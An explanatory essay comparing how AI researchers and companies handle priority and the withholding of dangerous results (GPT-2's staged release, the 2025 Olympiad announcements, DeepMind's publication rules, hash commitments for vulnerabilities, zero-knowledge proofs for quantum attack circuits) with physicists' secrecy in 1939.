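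That same day Dor Minzer, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard that OpenAI might soon publish a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Minzer had worked on related questions for seven years. A few months earlier, he and two doctoral students had proved a weaker version and were still writing it up. *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that they posted 95 pages three days after Minzer heard the news, with a note that the mathematics was complete but the text was not yet as they wanted it. OpenAI published its stronger result on 6 October in a batch of 722 manuscripts. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error and repaired fourteen.

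Minzer's proof would have been just as valid a month later, but he was afraid that nobody would notice it beside OpenAI's. He may have been too pessimistic, since the structural biologists Hill and Stein studied lost no citations when a rival beat them by less than a month. But those biologists had usually found the same thing as their rivals, whereas OpenAI's result was stronger than Minzer's, and a weaker theorem that appears second attracts little attention.

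### GPT-2 and its copies

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from the internet. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue it as a fairly coherent article. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI feared that people would flood the internet with machine-written text, and released a much smaller model instead.

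OpenAI immediately published a paper describing GPT-2 under the researchers' names, but withheld the trained model, a file of 1.5 billion numbers that makes the program work. The paper established OpenAI's claim to the discovery, and anybody could cite it. Joliot and Szilard could not publish their result and withhold the dangerous part in the same way, because that part was a single number, and a paper without it would have been worth little.

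OpenAI called its policy staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explains that OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the following months, leaving time between releases to look for misuse. The restraint itself produced a publication, since this report on it has fifteen authors.

The policy could work only if other laboratories also waited. Several did:

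- **Hugging Face**, a company that strongly favoured open research, trained its own version and promised not to release a larger model before OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that doing so would have been unfair to OpenAI, and that the company expected the wait to be short.
- **AI21**, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger but waited out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it.
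- **NVIDIA**, which makes the chips used to train such models, published the code for an even larger model and kept the model itself back. Someone at OpenAI told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity.

None of the three gave up much, because they could still publish their methods and OpenAI already had the credit for the model they were following.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, had more to gain from releasing a copy. In June 2019 he wrote in a blog post that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would release it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used computing power he valued at $43,000, which Google provided for free. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into a myth, which made copying it attractive because it was "much cooler to do something scary". He also assumed OpenAI was hoarding the model out of greed.

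Leahy emailed OpenAI and was talking to its head of policy, Jack Clark, by the next day. Clark explained in more detail how propagandists might use the model. Leahy took the risk more seriously after that but still leaned towards release. Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very capable AI safe. The researcher conceded that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but argued that AI laboratories would one day build something dangerous and would by then need a custom of letting a cautious developer take its time. Leahy changed his mind immediately. He did not want to be remembered as the first to break such a custom.

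He lost little by withholding his copy, which turned out to be much worse than the original and might have embarrassed him if released. By then his blog post had made him known well beyond AI research. He went on to co-found EleutherAI, a research group, and Conjecture, a safety company he led until 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Connor Leahy*.

In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a working copy of the full GPT-2 model. They and their colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they wanted other researchers to build on it. The students had emailed some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice and received no answer, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy staff. They used about $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, most of it on failed attempts. Gokaslan thought a patient person could reproduce the model for under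 $10,000.

Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google's generosity was partly commercial. Google rented out computers that used its own chips, which for a time were the easiest to train such models on, and more papers from researchers using them meant better advertising. Google's staff asked the students to release the model quietly because they did not want headlines about Google giving away dangerous computing power.

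As *How to Share Dangerous AI* points out, the students gained recognition that their earlier work could not have brought them, since neither had a background in language models. Cohen also had a serious argument, telling MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed people who wanted to copy it. His interest in being noticed does not make this argument wrong, though it may have made it easier for him to accept.

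In September researchers at the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November. It acknowledged in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that larger models had come out since August, but said it had kept to its plan to provide a test case of a complete staged release. Someone at OpenAI admitted to Shevlane that the copies had contributed to the decision to release the full model. Shevlane estimates that the policy kept malicious users from getting a comparable model for four to seven months.

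### Whether withholding was a form of publicity

Many researchers argued that GPT-2 was an ordinary advance on published work, and that OpenAI was calling it dangerous to advertise it as a breakthrough. University researchers already resented the large companies for attracting more than their share of citations.

Shevlane explains that OpenAI could hardly have avoided the charge, because a new and powerful ability makes a model both dangerous and impressive. A laboratory that warns that its model is dangerous is therefore also claiming that it is impressive. Szilard did not have this problem in 1939 because he asked for silence in private letters. OpenAI had to warn publicly because it did not know who would try to copy the model.

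The warning brought attention and, by Leahy's account, even attracted someone to copy the model. That does not prove that OpenAI withheld the model to get attention. Around the same time, Google, Microsoft and Facebook quietly withheld certain models because of possible misuse. They could still publish papers about those models, so they did not need publicity to make up for lost credit. OpenAI also spent months studying misuse, which is more work than a publicity stunt would need. It probably wanted both to prevent misuse and to get attention, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

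### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students, asked AI companies to wait before announcing how well their models had done on that year's problems. They made the request as a courtesy to the students, who could then enjoy their medals without competition from machines. Nobody thought the results dangerous. The companies had little to lose by complying, since they had to wait only a few days.

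OpenAI and Google DeepMind later described the request differently, in statements that Willison collected on his weblog. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, said the Olympiad's board had originally asked all AI laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their due applause. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that a board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had done so.

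Both may have been telling the truth. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered its model; OpenAI had tested its model on the problems separately. Google, which was working with the organisers, could easily have heard a fuller version of the request than OpenAI, which spoke to a single board member.

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July at about six in the evening in eastern Australia, where the contest took place. A grader recalled in *IMO 2025* (2025) that the announcement came within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At the celebratory dinner afterwards, employees of another AI company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. Google DeepMind waited until Monday 21 July to announce its result, after the organisers had certified it and given permission.

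The two models had solved the same five of the six problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) concludes that those five were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, so being first by two days mattered little scientifically. It mattered more commercially; an investor recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that OpenAI's 2021 fundraising slides had included an Olympiad gold medal.

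Google had the better evidence, because outside experts had marked its answers. But Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, published the following month, described both gold medals as unofficial and mentioned OpenAI's first. Google gained little from waiting except some goodwill among mathematicians. If companies cannot keep to one date out of consideration for teenage contestants, a request to wait for years would need clearer terms than this one had, including at least the same text and end date for every company.

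### Employers who decide what appears

OpenAI and Google decided for themselves when to announce, but their employees usually cannot make that choice. On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former members of staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

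DeepMind embargoed strategically important papers on generative AI to protect its business by keeping competitors from using them. Staff also found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products, even though users might have wanted to see it. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field.

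The scientists complained about their careers. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* relays the view that researchers who cannot publish have little future in research. Six months is a long time in this field. The first full copy of GPT-2 appeared about six months after the original, so an embargoed author has to expect that someone else may publish the same idea first. The company's files would show who had the idea earlier, but outsiders cannot see them.

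Some of the researchers left. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks where researchers work. In 2023 DeepMind was hiring about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 the ratio had fallen to two to one. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules.

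The rules were probably not the main reason people left. Current and former staff told Nolan about low morale, better offers elsewhere and pressure to build products. Of those who left in the year before August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI, where very few employees publish regularly. People who cared most about publishing would more likely have gone to a university. Still, these companies pay researchers far more than the salary supplement Szilard had in mind for young physicists, and their staff continue to complain about not publishing, so money evidently does not make up for the lack of a public record.

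Meta made a similar change in 2025. The Information reported that its research laboratory, FAIR, would have to put papers through an additional review before publication. Yann LeCun, who had co-founded the laboratory, was so annoyed that he told colleagues he might resign as its chief scientist. He was free to object because his reputation did not depend on his next paper. A spokesperson replied that Meta had not prevented researchers from publishing, according to heise's *FAIR*.

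By late 2026 the arguments had spread beyond research papers. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes Reuters' finding that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish about their models. In November, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), DeepMind employees in London were objecting to legally binding limits on what they could say in public.

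### Comparison with 1939

In the spring of 1939, only groups in Paris and at Columbia were counting the neutrons from fission. By contrast, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full GPT-2 before it finished releasing the model, and many more could have done so. Fewer groups can build the most expensive models. GPT-3, released in 2020, took far more computing to train, and students could no longer get that much for free. An agreement about the largest models might therefore need only a handful of companies, which is closer to Szilard's situation. But researchers move between those companies all the time and take what they know with them.

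**Cost of copying.** Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent his radium, and a well-equipped laboratory could make the measurement in a few weeks. Shevlane estimates that copying GPT-2 cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019. By 2024 anyone could train a model of that class for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). A student may be able to afford to copy a model only a few years after it was limited to a few laboratories, so withholding it delays copying for a limited time. That may be enough if somebody uses the time to prepare defences. Keeping Fermi's carbon measurement secret was useful for longer, mainly because the Germans got their own measurement wrong.

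The physicists' withheld papers belonged to their authors, as Tolman confirmed in 1946, but a paper written at an AI company does not belong to the researcher who wrote it. The company can stop a harmless paper, publish a dangerous one over the researcher's objections, and keep the credit. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper on the fluid equations has OpenAI as its author, although mathematicians worked on it with the AI models. Company control does make restraint easier to enforce, because a chief executive can hold back a whole laboratory's work with one decision, whereas Szilard had to persuade physicists one at a time.

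The Paris group feared that secrecy would make it harder to fund nuclear power. AI companies, by contrast, often earn more by keeping a method secret, partly because patents give them little protection. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017 and patented parts of it, but 许 reports Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, as saying that nobody paid Google for it. A company that withholds a dangerous method therefore has less to lose than Joliot did, and outsiders have less reason to believe that concern about danger is the motive. Leahy suspected OpenAI of greed, much as British physicists had suspected Szilard when he took out patents.

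A physicist in 1939 could not have become famous for counting the neutrons released in fission if he had kept the number secret. Both companies at the Olympiad became famous in roughly that way, because anyone could check their models' solutions even though neither company explained how to train such a model. This should make restraint much easier, since a company gets recognition immediately and can keep the dangerous part to itself. But rivals also learn from the announcement that the result is possible. OpenAI started its work on the fluid equations after hearing only a rumour, and its thousands of agents needed less than four days. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had been keeping a dangerous result secret, the rumour alone might have led a rival to reproduce it.

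The two periods are most alike in how little people knew about their rivals. The Paris group imagined many competitors and rushed its first letter to London by air. Minzer heard a rumour and finished a paper in three days. In both periods, the people with the least reputation also had the most to lose from waiting. Leahy's change of mind suggests that Szilard's approach might have worked better in conversation. Leahy could raise his objections with two people who answered them the same week, and the one who persuaded him began by admitting that the immediate danger was small. Joliot, by contrast, got a letter and some telegrams from people he had little reason to trust.

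The three cases can show how AI researchers respond to delay and competition, but they are weak evidence of what those researchers would do if they believed a result could kill people. None of them involves a scientist who gave up priority to keep a dangerous result secret. OpenAI published its paper, and later reported finding no malicious use of the versions of GPT-2 it had released by then. The Olympiad companies had nothing dangerous to hide, and DeepMind was guarding trade secrets. The war also did more than any promise of credit to persuade American physicists to withhold their results in 1940, and there was no such war in the AI cases.

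Better examples may exist that nobody outside the companies knows about. A researcher who finds a dangerous method and persuades an employer to keep it secret leaves no paper, announcement or quarrel for journalists to report. The physicists' withheld papers became widely known because the *Physical Review* had kept a list and printed many of them after the war, but no journal keeps such a list for AI companies.

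## Proving a result without publishing it in AI and cryptography

The AI companies at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad could let anyone check their results, but researchers whose result is dangerous cannot. Cryptographers have two tools that can help. A hash commitment proves that a document existed by a certain date. A zero-knowledge proof shows a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2026, Anthropic used hash commitments for software flaws, and Google used both tools for a method of breaking codes.

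### How a hash commitment works

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a document of any length into a short code, called its hash. The same document always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. If the function is good, nobody can recover a document from its hash or find two documents with the same hash.

Suppose Szilard and Zinn had owned a computer in March 1939 and wanted to record their neutron count without revealing it. They could have taken four steps:

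1. Write the document, m: "Each fission of uranium releases about 2.0 neutrons."
2. Add a long string of random characters, r.
3. Compute the hash of the two together, c = H(r, m), and print c in a newspaper.
4. Publish m and r once the danger has passed, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

The random text prevents guessing. Without it, if Joliot had guessed the wording of the sentence, he could have hashed it with every number from 0.1 to 5.0 and found the match within fifty tries. If r is 128 random bits, he would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ strings for each number.

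Authors could cheat if they found two documents with the same hash, because they could choose later which one to reveal. For a hash of n bits, finding such a pair takes about 2ⁿᐟ² attempts, or about 5 × 10³³ for 224 bits. A billion computers, each testing a billion documents a second, would need about 160 million years.

A commitment proves that the document existed when the hash appeared in print. It does not prove that the document is true, that the person who published the hash wrote it, or that the author made only one prediction. A physicist unsure of the neutron count could have published separate hashes for 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and later revealed only the document with the right number. Readers can guard against this only if they can see all of an author's commitments and expect the author to account for each.

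Unlike the Academy's sealed deposits, a hash commitment does not require an institution to store anything, but the author has to keep the exact document and the random text. If Doeblin had left only a hash in 1940 and his notebook had been lost, nobody could have recovered his mathematics.

### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so describing them would be irresponsible. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. For flaws they mentioned without details, they published hashes and promised to replace each one with the underlying document within 135 days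 of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. They conceded in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty".

By 2 November Anthropic had 7,349 hashes on a public ledger. Until the company tells the maintainers about a flaw, the entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic then adds the date of discovery and the flaw's severity, and names the software when the disclosure period ends. If it withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the list, marked as withdrawn. This makes it harder for Anthropic to reveal only the successful commitments, because anyone can count the rest.

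The dates are less reliable. Each "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can be sure only of the day the hash became public. Seaborg's plutonium letter had a similar weakness, since the journal took the letter's 1941 date from its authors.

An entry also does not show that Anthropic found the flaw first. The security company VulnCheck points to a flaw that another company, AISLE, had discovered and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. But Carlini and his colleagues wanted readers to be able to hold them to their claims about the model, and this seems to have mattered more to Anthropic than establishing priority.

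They also set a deadline, which the Royal Society did not do for Halban and Kowarski's papers. With a deadline, the finders know they will get credit, but the danger may continue after it passes. By November, as far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported.

### Google's hidden circuits

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden result is correct, which a hash cannot. For example, suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is which. The man puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who could not tell the balls apart would guess right half the time, and would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right twenty times in a row. After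 twenty correct answers, the man is almost certain that the balls differ, but has learned nothing else about them. Modern versions replace the questions and answers with a computation, so an author can publish a single file for anyone to check.

Google used such a proof for a result about elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much of the internet. The owner of a bitcoin has a secret number, the private key, from which an ordinary computer can calculate a public key. An ordinary computer cannot feasibly work backwards from the public key to the private key, but a large enough quantum computer could, using a method the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. Nobody has built one that large, so people deciding when to replace their cryptography need to know how large it would have to be.

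Around the middle of 2025, Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to carry out the attack with about a tenth of the resources. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he recalls that he had published similar improvements before, but this time he met objections. He and his colleagues compromised by publishing the attack's resource requirements with a zero-knowledge proof and keeping the circuits (the exact sequences of operations) secret.

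Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units, could find a private key in about nine minutes. That was almost twenty times fewer than earlier estimates. They argued that the figure had to be public because people who overestimate the resources an attack requires may put off defending themselves. But they worried that an unsupported figure could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, so they needed a proof.

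The proof concerns the most expensive step of the attack, which is adding two points on the curve. Google produced it as follows:

1. Google's researchers committed to the secret circuit by publishing its hash.
2. They wrote a program that uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,000 random test problems, which stops them from choosing problems they know the circuit can solve.
3. The program runs the circuit on every problem and checks the answers.
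4. Other software produces a proof that a circuit of the stated size passed, without revealing the circuit.

If a circuit gives a wrong answer on a fraction e of inputs, it passes all 9,000 tests with probability (1 − e)⁹⁰⁰⁰. A circuit that is wrong on 1% of inputs would practically never pass, but one that is wrong on 0.1% would pass about once in 8,000 attempts. A dishonest author could therefore keep altering a slightly faulty circuit until a version passed. That would hardly matter here, because Shor's method needs the circuit to work only on most inputs.

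Readers also have to trust the software. In April the security company Trail of Bits used bugs in Google's code to produce a false proof that passed the check (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

Google's researchers thus had a public, dated claim under their own names that others could check immediately. The Columbia physicists could not have made such a claim in 1939, even with modern computers, because a zero-knowledge proof works for statements that a computer can verify, such as whether a circuit adds correctly. It could show that a file of detector readings implies two neutrons per fission, but not that anyone had taken the readings. Publishing the proof would also have revealed the number of neutrons, which was the information to be kept secret.

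### Two months of secrecy

Babbush and Neven (2026) announced the work on 31 March in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* and urged other research teams to use the same method. On 1 June Gidney congratulated a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, on matching Google's hidden circuits. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) use about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's and between 6.5 and 10 percent fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Schrottenloher published the whole design and the code.

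Gidney was not surprised. His team had already explained the key technique, a more efficient way to multiply, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm, and had known anyone who read it might make the connection. But he doubts the secret would have lasted even without that paper. When a team announces a solution and refuses to share it, people who had never thought about the problem start working on it. They also know a solution exists, which may be the hardest part. A criminal or a hostile government also learns from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly."

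Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, agrees with him and argues that in a field where everyone uses the same published techniques, a team cannot hide a design for long if it publishes how well the design performs. Ivezic runs a consulting firm that helps clients prepare for quantum attacks, so he has a commercial interest in open estimates, but the events support his argument.

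The attention that Gidney described soon led to better circuits than Google's. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports on an open contest in which more than a hundred people, working with AI agents, tried to reduce the computing resources needed for the same step. They sought the lowest score, calculated by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of resource-intensive operations. The best score fell from 10.75 billion to about 1.5 billion by 26 July, half of Google's 3 billion. Long and colleagues call the comparison contextual because the circuits do slightly different jobs and the two teams counted resources differently. Every improvement went on a public leaderboard, so entrants gained recognition by publishing quickly. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both the Google paper and *ECDSA.Fail*.

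How much the announcement helped Schrottenloher is unclear, since he could have read the earlier paper on multiplication anyway. But he knew from Google's figures what was possible, and he set out to match them. The proof had also revealed two features of the design, although Babbush and colleagues considered both unsurprising. The two months of secrecy helped defenders little, because Google itself does not plan to finish replacing its vulnerable cryptography until 2029.

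The proof protected the researchers' credit much better than it protected their secret. Schrottenloher and the contest's entrants both compared their circuits with Google's, and nobody suggested that anyone had reached the result before Google. Kowarski had the opposite experience with his sealed reactor formula.

### The joint statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the public was in no immediate danger and that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They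 supported its call for a faster move to the post-quantum standards, and planned to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

Both companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and said they were adding safeguards to stop models from helping develop new attacks. They did not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

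The statement makes no provision for dates or credit. It names no researcher, includes no hash and does not promise later publication. Without the timelines, outsiders cannot tell which company found its weakness first, or whether both found the same one. The companies did not explain why they withheld the timelines, but publishing them might show a rival how quickly a model can do such work. Government files presumably record what each company reported and when, as the uranium committee's files did for Seaborg, but only officials can see those records.

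The companies could have published a hash with little extra risk. They had already revealed that the weaknesses existed, and an attacker would have learned nothing more from a single hash of all the documents with random text added. The hash would have proved that the companies had the results by 5 December, but not when they found them. The researchers would probably have benefited more than their employers, who received public attention anyway. A cryptographer who breaks a widely used system can normally build a career on it, but these researchers cannot show the work to their next employer.

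The announcement gave rivals some help. They now know that AI models can find such weaknesses, and that they need not look for these particular ones in the post-quantum standards. The companies could hardly have avoided this, because they wanted other organisations to switch to those standards.

Anthropic did publish some cryptographic results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in operation. In 2026, then, the company published some results, committed to others by hash and kept others entirely secret. The choice apparently depended on whether the flaw endangered real systems and how quickly someone could repair it.

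The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, argued against slowing cryptographic research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or "a handful of AI laboratories". She supported careful disclosure, including delays while experts assess a discovery and prepare defences, but distinguished this from delaying the discovery itself. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which the article mentions. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their statement.

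Joliot had made a similar point in 1939 about laboratories outside Szilard's agreement. The point applies more strongly to mathematics, because a rival needs no uranium or graphite. Schrottenloher's two months are a good example. If Goldwasser is right, the two companies can expect someone else to find and perhaps publish their results, and their researchers will then need evidence that they had the results first.

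### Credit for waiting

Security researchers use coordinated vulnerability disclosure for results that are dangerous only for a limited time. The person who finds a software flaw tells the maintainers privately, gives them time to fix it and then publishes it. The public notice often names the finder, which resembles the acknowledgment that Breit promised American physicists in 1940, but many organisations also set a deadline for publication.

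The custom of reporting software flaws privately before publishing them works because the maintainers want the report, can confirm that it is correct and can usually end the danger with a patch. The danger from uranium fission had no such fix. Babbush and colleagues argue that weaknesses in elliptic-curve cryptography take longer to fix than the few months an ordinary embargo lasts, and that withholding the circuits was therefore consistent with the custom.

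Many companies also pay outsiders "bug bounties" for reporting flaws. These payments are closer to Szilard's salary supplement than anything the physicists received, although they reward the discovery, not how long the researcher waits to publish. Under its programme, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to disclose even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. A researcher who follows this rule cannot publish a hash and say what it refers to, so until permission is given, the company holds the only outside record of the date of the discovery.

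When an AI system finds a security flaw, the credit may not go to a person. OpenAI asks for its discoveries to be credited to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark", which names a team and its AI tool, so a researcher who directed the tool gets no public record. OpenAI also leaves its disclosure timelines open-ended by default, which is considerate towards maintainers but leaves the credit without a fixed date.

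Like *PLoS Biology*, some machine-learning conferences protect authors after a rival has published. NeurIPS and ICLR, for example, tell reviewers not to hold very recent papers against a submission, typically those from the previous few months. These rules would help someone in Minzer's position, but not someone who had withheld a paper for six years, as Turner did. A conference could extend the protection to authors who had published a hash before the rival's paper appeared and could now reveal the document behind it. Reviewers would have to judge whether that document contained the result.

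The devices protect different things:

| Device | Date | Recognition | Careers | Money | Does it help rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Yes, from the day the hash is public | Only once opened | Little until opened | No | Hardly, unless the author describes the result |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if published with a hash | Yes, at once | Yes, if the authors are named | No | Yes, it shows what is possible |
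| Joint statement of December 2026 | Only that the results existed by 5 December | For the companies | No | No | Yes, it shows that weaknesses exist |
| Coordinated disclosure | In the maintainer's files | Usually, after the fix | Yes, if it names a person | Sometimes, through a bounty | Little while the report is private |
| Concurrent-work rule | No | Partly | Yes, the paper can still appear | No | No, it requires no early announcement |
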